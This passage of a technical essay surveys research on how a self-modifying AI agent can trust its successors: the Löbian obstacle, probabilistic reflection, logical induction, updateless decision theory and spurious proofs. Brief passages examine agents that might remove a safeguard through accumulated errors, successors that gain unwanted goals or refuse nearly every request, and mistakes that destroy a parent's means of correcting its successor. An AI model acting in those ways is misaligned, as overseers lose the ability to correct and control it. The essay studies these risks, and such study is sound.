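1. If the agent knows N, then N is true, so the agent does not know N.
2. So the agent does not know N, which is what N states. We have now proved N.
3. By necessitation, the agent knows N, which contradicts line 2.

This argument needs only the rule that knowledge is true, necessitation and a self-referring sentence, all of which the paper accepts. It does not use axiom 4. The argument does not apply to belief, because a belief can be false.

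A parent that believes only what it has proved can't drop axiom 4, because T proves the axiom for provability. Logicians can define unusual versions of □ for which T proves its own consistency. But Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, notes that these versions violate Löb's conditions and that using one would not entitle a reasoner to any new arithmetical belief.

### Entitlement to believe that a theory is consistent

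Horsten defends a different source of trust. Philosophers sometimes distinguish justification, which consists of reasons, from entitlement, which is a right to hold a belief without having reasons for it. Horsten argues that someone who accepts PA can become entitled to believe that it is consistent, and can even know this, by reflecting in three stages:

1. She notices that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
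2. She realises that finding a contradiction would destroy her commitment to PA. She must now either become less confident in PA or believe that it is consistent.
3. She uses code numbers to express "PA is consistent" as a sentence of arithmetic.

At the second stage, she makes explicit something she was already relying on, without arguing for consistency. Horsten allows her to retreat instead, as some mathematicians do with ZFC. They keep using it although they are not certain that nobody will ever find a contradiction in it.

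She has this entitlement only if she was already justified in believing the axioms. Suppose a man believes everything a guru teaches because he assumes that the guru is holy. He could notice that he relies on the guru and conclude that the guru is reliable, but he would not be entitled to that conclusion. Similarly, a parent whose axioms are merely built in gains no entitlement by reflecting on them unless something justifies them.

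Horsten's argument covers only consistency, but the trust derivation uses the soundness schema. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses principles under which anyone who accepts a theory T of arithmetic must also accept, for each formula φ, "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". This would be enough for a parent whose goal can be stated in arithmetic. But the commitment is not evidence that T is sound, because the same principles would commit someone who accepted a false theory to trusting all its theorems.

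Even a justified parent would face the obstacle one level up. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent believe in its logic from outside that logic, and extend this belief to other agents' proofs. A critic replies that this creates a stronger system, which justifies trust in the original logic, T, but not in itself. The parent could then approve a successor that used T, but not one that had also reflected on T as the parent had. Reflecting again would repeat the problem. If the designers built a reflection rule into the parent's program, the parent would need to trust that rule too.

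### Whether the warrant passes to the successor

In *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences*, Horsten discusses two ways a warrant can pass from one occasion or person to another. One is memory, which the philosopher Tyler Burge holds can preserve a warrant. On his view, a mathematician who remembers a theorem she proved last year is still warranted in believing it, even if she has forgotten the proof, and she does not need the reliability of her memory as a premise.

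Burge once made a similar claim about testimony and extended it to proofs by computer. On this view, someone who hears a theorem from a mathematician could gain a warrant for believing it that is as independent of experience as the mathematician's. Burge later withdrew the claim because understanding what somebody says depends partly on perception. On his later view, the hearer can still gain knowledge, but the warrant is partly empirical.

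A successor could inherit its parent's warrant for the axioms, much as a later self inherits warrant through memory or a hearer does through testimony. It could then reflect on T and become entitled to believe that T is consistent. But this doesn't settle whether the parent should switch the successor on, because the parent needs a warrant for relying on conclusions that the successor has not yet reached.

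On Burge's account, a person can also be entitled to a false belief, for example when their normally reliable memory fails. A successor could likewise be entitled to believe that a pair of numbers was correct, write it into the registers and lose $1,000. Even a small chance of such a mistake can outweigh the $20 reward, so a parent that relied on entitlement instead of proof would need to estimate how often the beliefs its successor was entitled to were false.

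## Replacing proof with probability

A parent that estimates how often its successor will be wrong only needs the soundness schema, "if T proves φ, then φ", to be likely enough, and does not have to prove it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the register example, T cannot prove that a proof in favour of the wrong pair (5, 5) would be correct. But the laws of probability allow a parent that is certain the pair is wrong to be 99 per cent sure that T is consistent, and so at least 99 per cent sure that T contains no such proof.

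Armstrong did not show that agents with such beliefs would approve successors like themselves. To approve one, the parent needs beliefs about beliefs, including its own, and self-referring sentences could make those beliefs contradictory too.

### Knowing one's own probabilities, but not exactly

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent language able to describe its own sentences cannot also define "true" for all of them. If it could, it would contain the sentence "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz found a partial way around this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their language has a symbol, P, for the probabilities that the system itself gives to sentences. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, these probabilities obey a reflection principle:

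If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the system gives probability 0.7 to "the shelf will hold", then the system is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.699999 and 0.700001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This small gap prevents a contradiction. Let Q be the sentence "P(Q) is less than 0.3", meaning that you assign Q a probability of less than 30 per cent.

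- If P(Q) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of this. But this is what Q states, so P(Q) would be 1.
- If P(Q) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that, and so certain that Q is false. P(Q) would then be 0.
- So P(Q) is exactly 0.3.

Any open interval around 0.3 contains numbers on both sides of it, so the system cannot use the principle to determine whether P(Q) is below 0.3. From outside, we can see that Q is false, because it states that P(Q) is less than 0.3 and P(Q) is exactly 0.3. For any positive fraction we could name, the system is certain that P(Q) is not below 0.3 by that much or more, yet it assigns a 30 per cent probability to P(Q) being below 0.3.

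### What such a system cannot believe about itself

A parent of this kind would want to believe that a successor of the same design also has sensible probabilities. Unfortunately, it can't believe this even of itself. Call probabilities coherent if they obey the usual laws and give every theorem probability 1. A post titled *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves that a coherent system obeying the reflection principle must give probability zero to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey the principle. We can see why by changing the number in Q:

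1. Let Q now be "P(Q) is less than 0.99". By the same reasoning as before, P(Q) = 0.99.
2. Let R be the claim that P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle. If R is true, P(Q) cannot be below 0.99, so Q is false.
3. The system can follow this argument, so it knows that R and Q cannot both be true. Since Q has probability 0.99, R has at most 0.01.
4. With 0.9999 in place of 0.99, R has at most 0.0001. The number can be as close to 1 as we like, so R has probability zero.

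The post came out of an attempt to let a system strengthen itself gradually. If R had even a small positive probability, the system could assume R, reason from it, and repeat the process, but it could not start if the probability were zero.

Agents can also still put things off forever. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions a short report by Fallenstein, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, on a new form of the paradox in which every agent leaves a button for its successors to press. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* confirms that Christiano's reflective probabilities are vulnerable to it, and adds that it was unclear whether they overcame the Löbian obstacle.

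The essay *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives a similar result for agents that share a reflective oracle, which sometimes answers at random. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise may either press it or not. Suppose the probability of a press at some step or later were below 1. The probability of a press after that step would also be below 1, so the agent at that step would have to press the button, which would make the first probability 1. This is a contradiction, so the probability of a press at that step or later must be 1 for every step. But no particular agent has to press the button, so the oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to a press even if nobody ever presses it.

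Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference, as is the case with discounted utility.

### A market in unproved sentences

Christiano's system gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, and computing these probabilities is not feasible. A parent that has to work out which sentences are true needs probabilities for those it has not yet proved or refuted. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes this point about FairBot, the program that cooperates if it proves that its opponent will. FairBot either finds the proof or does not, but an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some confidence before it has a proof.

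Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about provable statements. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces perfect coherence with a weaker requirement based on an imaginary stock market.

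A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ is the price at which it will buy or sell these shares, so 50 per cent means 50 cents. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of established sentences, and the reasoner announces new prices. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell at those prices. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. It exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.

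For example, suppose that a successor produces one provably correct answer a day, but the proofs take years to find. If the price of "today's answer is correct" stayed at 60 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy again, gaining 40 cents each time without limit. A logical inductor must not allow this, so its prices for these sentences approach $1 long before the theorem prover reaches the later answers. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices by considering more and more traders over time and setting prices that they cannot exploit.

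*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, compares the process to the way G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before verifying it.

A logical inductor can learn to trust a theory in the same way. On day n, an inductor based on PA assigns a probability to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n increases. The probability it assigns to PA being consistent, meaning that PA has no proof of a contradiction of any length, approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, which need not be high.

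If somebody offers a parent $20 to run a successor that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 and loses $1,000 if it finds one, the parent should accept only if the chance of a contradiction is below about 2 per cent. An inductor might eventually become confident enough to justify a run of limited length, but the theory does not guarantee that its probability of a contradiction will ever fall below 2 per cent for a run that never ends.

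### Trusting a later price

Logical inductors can also price sentences about their own prices. The price of "today's price for this sentence is below 30 cents" approaches 30 cents over time, much as the reflection principle gave probability 0.3 to Q. But a parent needs beliefs about future prices.

The inductor's price for a sentence today is approximately the price it expects to set on a chosen later day, but this is not enough for it to trust its later self. Suppose a parent gives φ a probability of one half and believes that its later self will discover whether φ is true, then set the price at $0 if φ is true and $1 if it is false. The expected later price is 50 cents, the same as today's, even though the parent expects its later self to be completely wrong about φ.

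The self-trust theorem excludes this kind of expectation in the long run. For a probability p, it states roughly that

today's probability of "φ is true, and my later probability for φ is above p"

is at least

p × today's probability of "my later probability for φ is above p".

Suppose that p is 0.9 and the parent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its later self will be more than 90 per cent sure of φ. The parent must then think there is at least about a 54 per cent chance that this will happen and φ is true. So if it assumes that its later self will be more than 90 per cent sure of φ, it should now be at least about 90 per cent sure too. This graded principle replaces "if φ is provable, then φ".

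The rough statement fails for some self-referential sentences. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ is below 0.9". If the parent assumes that the later probability is above 0.9, it can conclude that φ is false, so its own probability for φ under that assumption should be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by blurring the cutoff. The condition "above 0.9" gets no weight at 0.9, full weight at, for example, 0.901, and partial weight in between. The parent therefore can't use exact knowledge of the later probability to improve on it.

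To see how a parent could use the theorem, suppose that a suggester proposes one action each day, which gains $20 if it is right and loses $1,000 if it is wrong. The parent's later self has time to examine the action and takes it only if more than 99 per cent sure that it is right. If the self-trust inequality holds exactly, the parent can expect each action taken to gain, on average, at least

0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $9.80.

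The parent has not predicted any action or proved that its theory is sound, and its later self has exactly the same design.

But the theorem guarantees only that the errors shrink to zero in the limit, with no useful bound on how many days this takes. We could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the sequence would still meet the definition of a logical inductor, because a trader can't make unlimited profits in a finite number of days. If the parent has to decide on day 400 whether to switch on a successor, the theorem allows any price on that day. A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions, so the parent needs a decision theory as well.

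### Agents that would not choose to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent that maximises expected utility would want to change its later decisions. They define one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The agents may be a parent and its successor, or the same agent at two different times.

Many ordinary decision rules fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself to pay. An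 agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) pays because it does not update on the toss.

To compare agents that rewrite themselves with agents that do not, Demski and colleagues define an effective policy. A policy specifies an action for every possible observation. Suppose that a robot's policy is to turn right at a junction, but that on seeing a red light it uses a soldering iron to rewire itself to turn left there. A robot following the effective policy would look the same to an observer. It would go through the same motions with the iron without changing its circuits, and then turn left because its policy already specifies this.

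The fairness assumption is that policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. A fair environment can give a robot lower utility for turning left, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Without an assumption like this, no agent could be sure of wanting to keep its design, because the environment could lower the utility of agents that keep theirs.

UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility. For this version, the theorem that self-modification is never strictly better follows almost immediately, because every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good effective policy that does not. The paper calls this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision without knowing the outcome, so we learn little about the Vingean principle from the theorem.

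UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first choice is erased before the second, but it is told which attempt it is on. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it chooses red on the other attempt, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore chooses red, although a policy of pressing green twice would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

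The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that this never happens. It requires that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions, judged separately, also looks at least as good. Given fairness as well, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this conclusion rests on what the paper calls "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

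### Faith in joint argmax

A more detailed theorem for UDT 1.0 has the agent reason about how it will choose. It covers only modifications that fix a single action for a single other observation. Suppose that the parent is considering one that would force it to use the left-hand shelf tomorrow. The argument runs as follows:

1. By a version of the fairness assumption, the modification is worth the same as going through its motions today and using the left-hand shelf tomorrow by choice.
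2. This is worth no more than the best possible combination of an ordinary action today and an action tomorrow.
3. The parent expects to do at least as well as that best combination if it knows only that tomorrow's action will be the one that belongs to it, without knowing which action this is.
4. The parent is certain that this action is also the one that looks best when tomorrow's choice is judged separately.
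5. The parent knows that its decision rule picks whatever looks best, so it already expects to take that action.
6. So the modification is worth no more than the best ordinary action available today.

Step 3 is the assumption that Demski and colleagues call faith in joint argmax. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value, and "joint" refers to the two actions combined.

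Faith in joint argmax is a demanding assumption. It requires that whenever the parent has not worked out which option its rule will select, it expects at least as much utility from leaving the choice open as from forcing the option that currently looks best. Suppose the left-hand shelf has an expected utility of 0.6 and the right-hand shelf 0.5. If the parent thinks its rule is equally likely to select either shelf and learns nothing from the selection, it expects 0.55 from leaving the choice open, so it would rather force itself to use the left-hand shelf. If it instead treats the selection of the right-hand shelf as evidence that this shelf is better than it seemed, leaving the choice open might be worth 0.6 or more.

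The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle, because although the parent doesn't have to know its later action, it must either estimate the action's value as accurately as if it did or overestimate it.

Logical induction is a natural candidate for replacing this assumption with one that a limited agent could satisfy. But updateless agents rely on their earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. The agent's observations would also have to include its own changing beliefs, and a sentence that lists all of tomorrow's probabilities is much longer than any sentence the inductor assigns a probability today. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified inductor that assigns probabilities to such sentences too, and Demski and colleagues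 hope it will contribute to a better theorem. They describe their present results as sketches.

### Letting the assumption fail by a small amount

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption by allowing the parent to undervalue its later choice by up to ε. In the shelf example, ε is 0.05. The note shows that the error enters the argument only once and does not grow, so no self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε.

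Steps 4 and 5 may also be slightly wrong, and these errors add up. If they contribute 0.02 and 0.01, the parent might prefer a modification by as much as 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. That might be enough for it to remove a safeguard, so the note also examines whether the errors shrink as the agent learns. The note proves that the average error approaches zero for an agent that faces the choice repeatedly and learns from its rewards, provided that its estimates track those rewards and its choices in different situations are suitably compatible.

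An average error can approach zero even if serious errors never stop. Suppose the error is 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 in all others. After a million rounds, the average of the seven errors over all rounds is only 0.000007, but another error will occur in round ten million.

In the note, the requirement that choices fit together is unnecessary if the agent commits to exploring. It must try every combination of actions infinitely often, but at a rate that falls towards zero. Under the fairness assumption, it can learn what an irreversible rewrite is worth without carrying it out, by choosing the later action the rewrite would make it take. But it still has to try bad combinations, including any that cost $1,000. An agent that makes only one decision cannot explore.

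These results also all assume that the parent and its later self share one set of prices. The note leaves open what happens if the successor has its own inductor, as a separately built machine might.

### Many decisions at 99 per cent

A parent that accepts probabilities can rely on patterns it has not proved and can trust a later self that uses the same theory, but it gives up the guarantee that every action will be safe. If T is sound, a successor that acts only on proofs in T never writes a wrong pair, however many requests it receives. If a successor instead acts when it is 99 per cent sure, and is right exactly 99 per cent of the time with independent errors, it gains $980 on average over 100 requests. The chance that it makes no mistakes in those 100 requests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Over 1,000 requests, the chance is less than one in 20,000. If a single mistake could destroy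 the parent's means of correcting the successor, a favourable average would not be enough to justify switching the successor on.

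## Whether a theorem settles what happens in the environment

A successor that acts only on proofs in T avoids every mistake if T is sound, but T is sound only if its axioms about the environment are true. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's basic model these axioms are easy to write down, because the environment has four convenient properties. The two registers have them too:

- The environment is known. The parent's axioms state what a write instruction does and what each pair of numbers pays.
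- It is deterministic, so each action has exactly one result.
- It is closed. Only the parent and its successor can change the registers, and no new information arrives from outside.
- It is sharply described. A pair of numbers either has the required sum and product or does not.

A warehouse has none of these properties, and neither does most of what a capable system would deal with.

Cryptographic security proofs can fail to protect a system when they treat an open environment as closed. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) describes an encryption system for which Michael Rabin gave a proof of security in 1979. He proved that any efficient way to break it would also be an efficient way to factor large numbers, which cryptographers assumed to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who could trick a user into decrypting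 a chosen message could break the system much more easily. Attackers have since broken other systems by studying their error messages or measuring how much power a computer uses while it decrypts. These attacks don't refute the theorems, because they use information that the theorems' descriptions of the attacker leave out.

A precise description is even harder to give when the goal is to do no harm. A comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* contrasts protecting a program from attack with showing that it doesn't threaten anything else. The second task requires first specifying in the proof every way the program's actions could damage the rest of the world. The comment's example is an attack on the database program MySQL that used only a sequence of normal, apparently innocent interactions.

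### A successor with sensors

Suppose the parent does not know whether a shelf is dry, but its successor will have a moisture sensor. T has an axiom that a dry shelf can bear 40 kilograms, but T alone does not prove that this shelf will bear 35 kilograms. The successor therefore adds the sensor's report, "the shelf is dry", to its axioms and uses them to prove that the shelf will bear the load. The first line of the trust derivation, which states that the successor acts only on proofs in T, is then false.

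The parent can easily handle a single sensor report. If T proves a statement using the added premise "the shelf is dry", then T alone proves "if the shelf is dry, then …". A parent that has the soundness schema for T can accept this conditional, add that the sensor is accurate, and conclude that the shelf will hold. The parent could also handle an endless series of reports if they all had the same form, such as "at step t the sensor reads n". But a capable successor might learn facts of any kind, for instance by measuring the timber or reading the manufacturer's manual, and the parent cannot list them all in advance.

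The repair is a general statement called the central trust lemma: whatever the successor believes is true of the world. The parent can prove it by considering how the successor comes to believe anything:

1. The successor's original axioms are true.
2. Its sensors add only true sentences.
3. Its rules of inference lead from true sentences only to other true sentences.
4. So after any number of observations and inferences, all its beliefs are true.

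If the successor believes that an action leads to the goal, the action does lead to the goal. The parent does not have to predict what the sensors will report, so the lemma is consistent with the Vingean principle.

To use the lemma, the parent needs a stronger theory than its successor's. The lemma refers to the truth of every sentence in the successor's language, and by Tarski's theorem the successor's own theory cannot define truth for that language. Set theory can define it if the parent represents the environment as a mathematical object, a set of things such as boxes, shelves and moments together with the relations between them. The parent can then define truth for short sentences and build up to longer ones, much as ZF does when it proves that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. But if the successor also reasons in full set theory, the Löbian obstacle returns, because the collection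 of all sets is not a set and the parent cannot repeat the construction.

Line 2 of the argument is also an assumption about hardware. A sensor stuck on "dry" would lead the successor to overload a damp shelf. An accurate sensor can lead to worse damage if one of the original axioms is false. Suppose T has an axiom that no shelf in the warehouse ever drops a load of less than 40 kilograms, and the successor sees a shelf drop a 35-kilogram load. Its beliefs now contradict each other, so it can prove that any action leads to the goal, including actions that have nothing to do with shelves. A person would give up the axiom about shelves, but ordinary logic has no rule for withdrawing an axiom.

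### A coin that only the suggester has seen

An agent that isn't sure of its axioms could give them probabilities, but it would lose a property of proof that the suggester–verifier design depends on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate this with a coin. An action pays $50 if the coin landed heads and $10 if it landed tails, and the agent accepts any action with an expected payment of at least $20. The expected payment is $30 (their paper gives $25, but the slip does not affect the argument), so a verifier that has not seen the coin approves the action.

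Suppose the suggester has seen the coin and proposes the action only on tails. The verifier's calculation is correct each time, but the action pays $10 whenever the agent takes it. If declining guarantees $20, the agent gets $20 on heads and $10 on tails, an average of $15, so it would do better to ignore the suggester.

A suggester cannot do this to a verifier that checks proofs. If T proves that an action leads to the goal, adding further facts to T, such as how the coin landed, cannot invalidate the proof. The verifier can therefore ignore what the suggester knows and why it chose this action. But new information can change an expected value, because an expected value is an average over the possibilities that the agent has not ruled out. The action is worth $30 to somebody who knows nothing about the coin, but $10 to somebody who knows that this suggester has proposed it.

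The verifier could take the proposal into account if it knew how the suggester chooses. Suppose the suggester always proposes the action on tails, and on heads proposes it with probability r. When it does make the proposal, the average payment is

(10 + 50r) / (1 + r),

which reaches $20 only if r is at least one third. But the original design allowed for a suggester that nobody understands, and then nobody knows r.

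The same difficulty arises between a parent and a better-informed successor. The parent's estimate of an action's value may be badly wrong in the cases where the successor would take that action. Results about trust between probabilistic agents therefore need a further assumption about how the successor's choice relates to the value of the chosen action, such as the faith in joint argmax that Demski and colleagues use.

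### Proofs about actions the agent does not take

In the formal model, "b leads to G" means the implication "if the agent takes b, then G." In ordinary logic, an implication is true whenever its first part is false. So an agent that can prove it will not write (5, 5) can also prove that if it writes (5, 5), the registers will hold the right numbers, and that if it writes (5, 5), the warehouse will burn down.

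This doesn't harm an agent that only needs an acceptable action. If the agent takes b, and "if b, then G" is true, then G follows, however odd the proof. It becomes a problem when an agent has to choose the better of two actions, because the agent must compare the action it takes with one it doesn't.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and that of its small universe, which pays whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

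We might expect the search to fail, since the $10 bill is obviously worth more. But let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent's theory can prove the following:

1. If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
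4. So if P has a proof, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof. If the search is long enough, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It can occur even when T is sound, unlike the mistakes that come from a false axiom about a shelf. The agent loses $5 even though its proof is valid and its axioms are true. "If I take the $10, I get $0" is true because the agent never takes the $10.

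Some obvious repairs are unreliable. For example, an agent could search for proofs about the two payments, shortest first, and act on what it finds. In this universe it would take the $10, because the genuine proofs are very short. But rewriting the universe's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way would lengthen the genuine proofs and hardly change the spurious ones, so the agent might find a spurious proof first.

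Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do doesn't help much either. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left at a junction, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. An agent that turns left only for this reason has learned nothing about the road on the right.

Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally at random gives it real evidence, but the evidence can mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a security guard applicant whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have predicted it, but an applicant with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

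A provability oracle offers a neater solution. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a post by a writer called cousin_it that develops an idea shared with Vladimir Nesov, gives an agent for updateless decision theory three rules:

1. If T proves that you will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payment that T proves would follow from it. If some action has no such payment, give up.
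3. Take the action with the highest payment.

A sound theory never triggers the first rule, which the post calls playing chicken with the universe. In the five-and-ten problem, T proves from the universe's code alone that taking the $10 pays $10. Suppose T also proved that taking the $10 pays $0. These payments contradict each other, so T would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The first rule would then make the agent take it, and T would have proved a falsehood. So if T is sound, it has no such spurious proof, and the agent takes the $10.

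The post applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and $1,000,000 in a second only if it foresees that the agent will take only the second. T proves that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes only the second.

This agent chooses well, but a parent that reasons in T would have difficulty approving it as a successor, because T cannot prove that it will take the $10. Such a proof would show that the agent does not take the $5, and the first rule would then make it take the $5. A parent with a stronger theory can prove that the agent will take the $10.

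### Successors with additional goals

The parent's criterion also permits a successor with goals that the parent does not have. Let B be a condition unrelated to the goal G, for example that the first number in the registers is odd. Suppose a successor writes a pair only after proving that it leads to both G and B. Any pair that leads to both leads to G, so the trust derivation still holds and the parent can switch this successor on.

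For a sum of 25 and a product of 144, the successor writes (9, 16) and earns $20. For a sum of 8 and a product of 12, the only possible pairs are (2, 6) and (6, 2). Neither starts with an odd number, so the successor leaves the registers at 0 and earns nothing. The parent's criterion allows this because it requires only "G or ∅".

Extra goals can also accumulate. The successor may build an agent that demands G, B and a further condition C, but it will not build one that drops B. After many generations, the agents might spend most of their effort on conditions the first parent never had, or refuse nearly every request, though G would still hold whenever they acted. If G doesn't cover electricity use, B could also be something expensive, such as keeping every light in the warehouse on.

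A parent that chose the successor with the highest expected utility would reject any B that cost it money, but would be indifferent to one that cost nothing. Demski and Garrabrant noted in 2019 that the existing results on trusting a more capable successor covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any result above a threshold. The later work on updateless agents was an attempt to extend those results to agents that maximise expected utility.

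### Hibbard's objection

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard doubts that proof gives an agent any special certainty about the world. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he argues that an agent can find patterns in its past observations but needs prior probabilities to predict future ones. These are the probabilities it gives to possible environments before it observes anything, and logic does not determine them. A shelf that has held for 200 days may be stable, or damp may be slowly weakening it, and an agent can build a valid proof on either assumption.

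Even finding the pattern requires a reliable memory, and any physical machine's memory can be corrupted. Hibbard concludes that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. He exempts proofs in pure mathematics, which do not depend on observation.

Supporters of proof reply that a successor's source code is much more like pure mathematics than like a physical object such as a shelf. According to MIRI, when Yudkowsky spoke of proofs in this context, he probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. Such proofs can be very long, because a self-improving agent may need to verify many changes to a large program. In a 2005 comment that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, whereas in a long argument from ordinary evidence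 the small chances of error at each step add up.

This reply covers proofs about the successor's verifier, but not a proof that the boxes will stay on the shelf, which needs axioms about timber and damp. Hibbard's point about memory also applies to code, since a proof about a program assumes that the processor runs it as written. But that assumption is much narrower than a theory of the whole environment, and engineers can test it. Hibbard's objection is therefore right about the claim "the boxes will not fall", but much weaker against "the successor will not stack boxes without checking their weight".

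Hibbard also argues that the Löbian obstacle would disappear if agents reasoned only about finite things. Using an estimate by Seth Lloyd, he puts the capacity of the universe at no more than 10¹²⁴ bits over the next trillion years. In a finite domain, "for every x" is shorthand for a finite list of cases, so in principle we can check every sentence and find it true or false. The resulting theory is consistent and complete. It also has too few numbers to encode all its own proofs, so it cannot express its own consistency. Hibbard concludes that Gödel's second theorem does not apply.

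But the parent needs to express something very similar. To trust its successor without predicting each action, it must be able to state that whatever the successor proves is true. A theory that cannot express claims about all those proofs avoids the paradox but does not give the parent grounds to trust its successor. Checking every case instead would again require exact prediction, and no agent inside the universe could hold the full list. Hibbard accepts that such an agent would often have to search for proofs and would miss some of them.

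### A reasoner inside the world it models

The idealised parent cannot exist in a finite universe. With an alphabet of twenty symbols, a machine that checked one string every 10⁻⁴³ seconds for a trillion years would finish checking only the strings of up to 48 symbols. The environment could also change during the search, so a shelf that was dry when the parent started might be damp before it found a proof.

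AIXI avoids this difficulty by being outside its environment. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it cannot reason about itself. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) propose a measure of intelligence for agents that are part of their environment. In their framework, which Fallenstein and Soares adopted, the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the framework still evaluates agents from the viewpoint of a super-intelligent designer, who selects an agent from outside and places it in the world.

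An agent inside the world cannot hold a fully detailed model of it, because the model would have to include the agent and so be at least as large as the agent that contains it. A compact description might still fit, since a program can contain its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent could know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of its universe. It could then work out only a small part of what these imply.

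Unlimited computation would not solve every problem for a parent inside the world, because its beliefs can change the things they describe. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of an unfinished road. If the builders look at the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else, no map can be accurate, however long the mapmaker thinks. Reflective oracles handle such cases by answering at random, but they still require agents with unlimited processing power.

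Demski and Garrabrant accept that a model can be useful even if nobody could run it, but they warn that what makes it impossible to run can sometimes make it too unlike what it models. AIXI's size is such a feature, because its best guarantees assume that the true environment is among the possibilities it considers, and an agent much smaller than its world cannot count on that. When the assumption fails, an agent's probabilities may oscillate forever, and it may draw the wrong conclusions about what causes what.

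## What changes when computation is limited

A parent with a deadline keeps the main guarantee of the ideal case, because a proof its verifier accepts is as good as it would be with unlimited time. The deadline matters for everything the parent has not proved. An unlimited parent can simulate any halting successor until it halts, but a parent with time for a million steps can't fully simulate a successor that takes two million. General proofs about the successor's design therefore become more important, but the parent has to find them in time and decide what to do if it doesn't.

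### The cost of finding a proof

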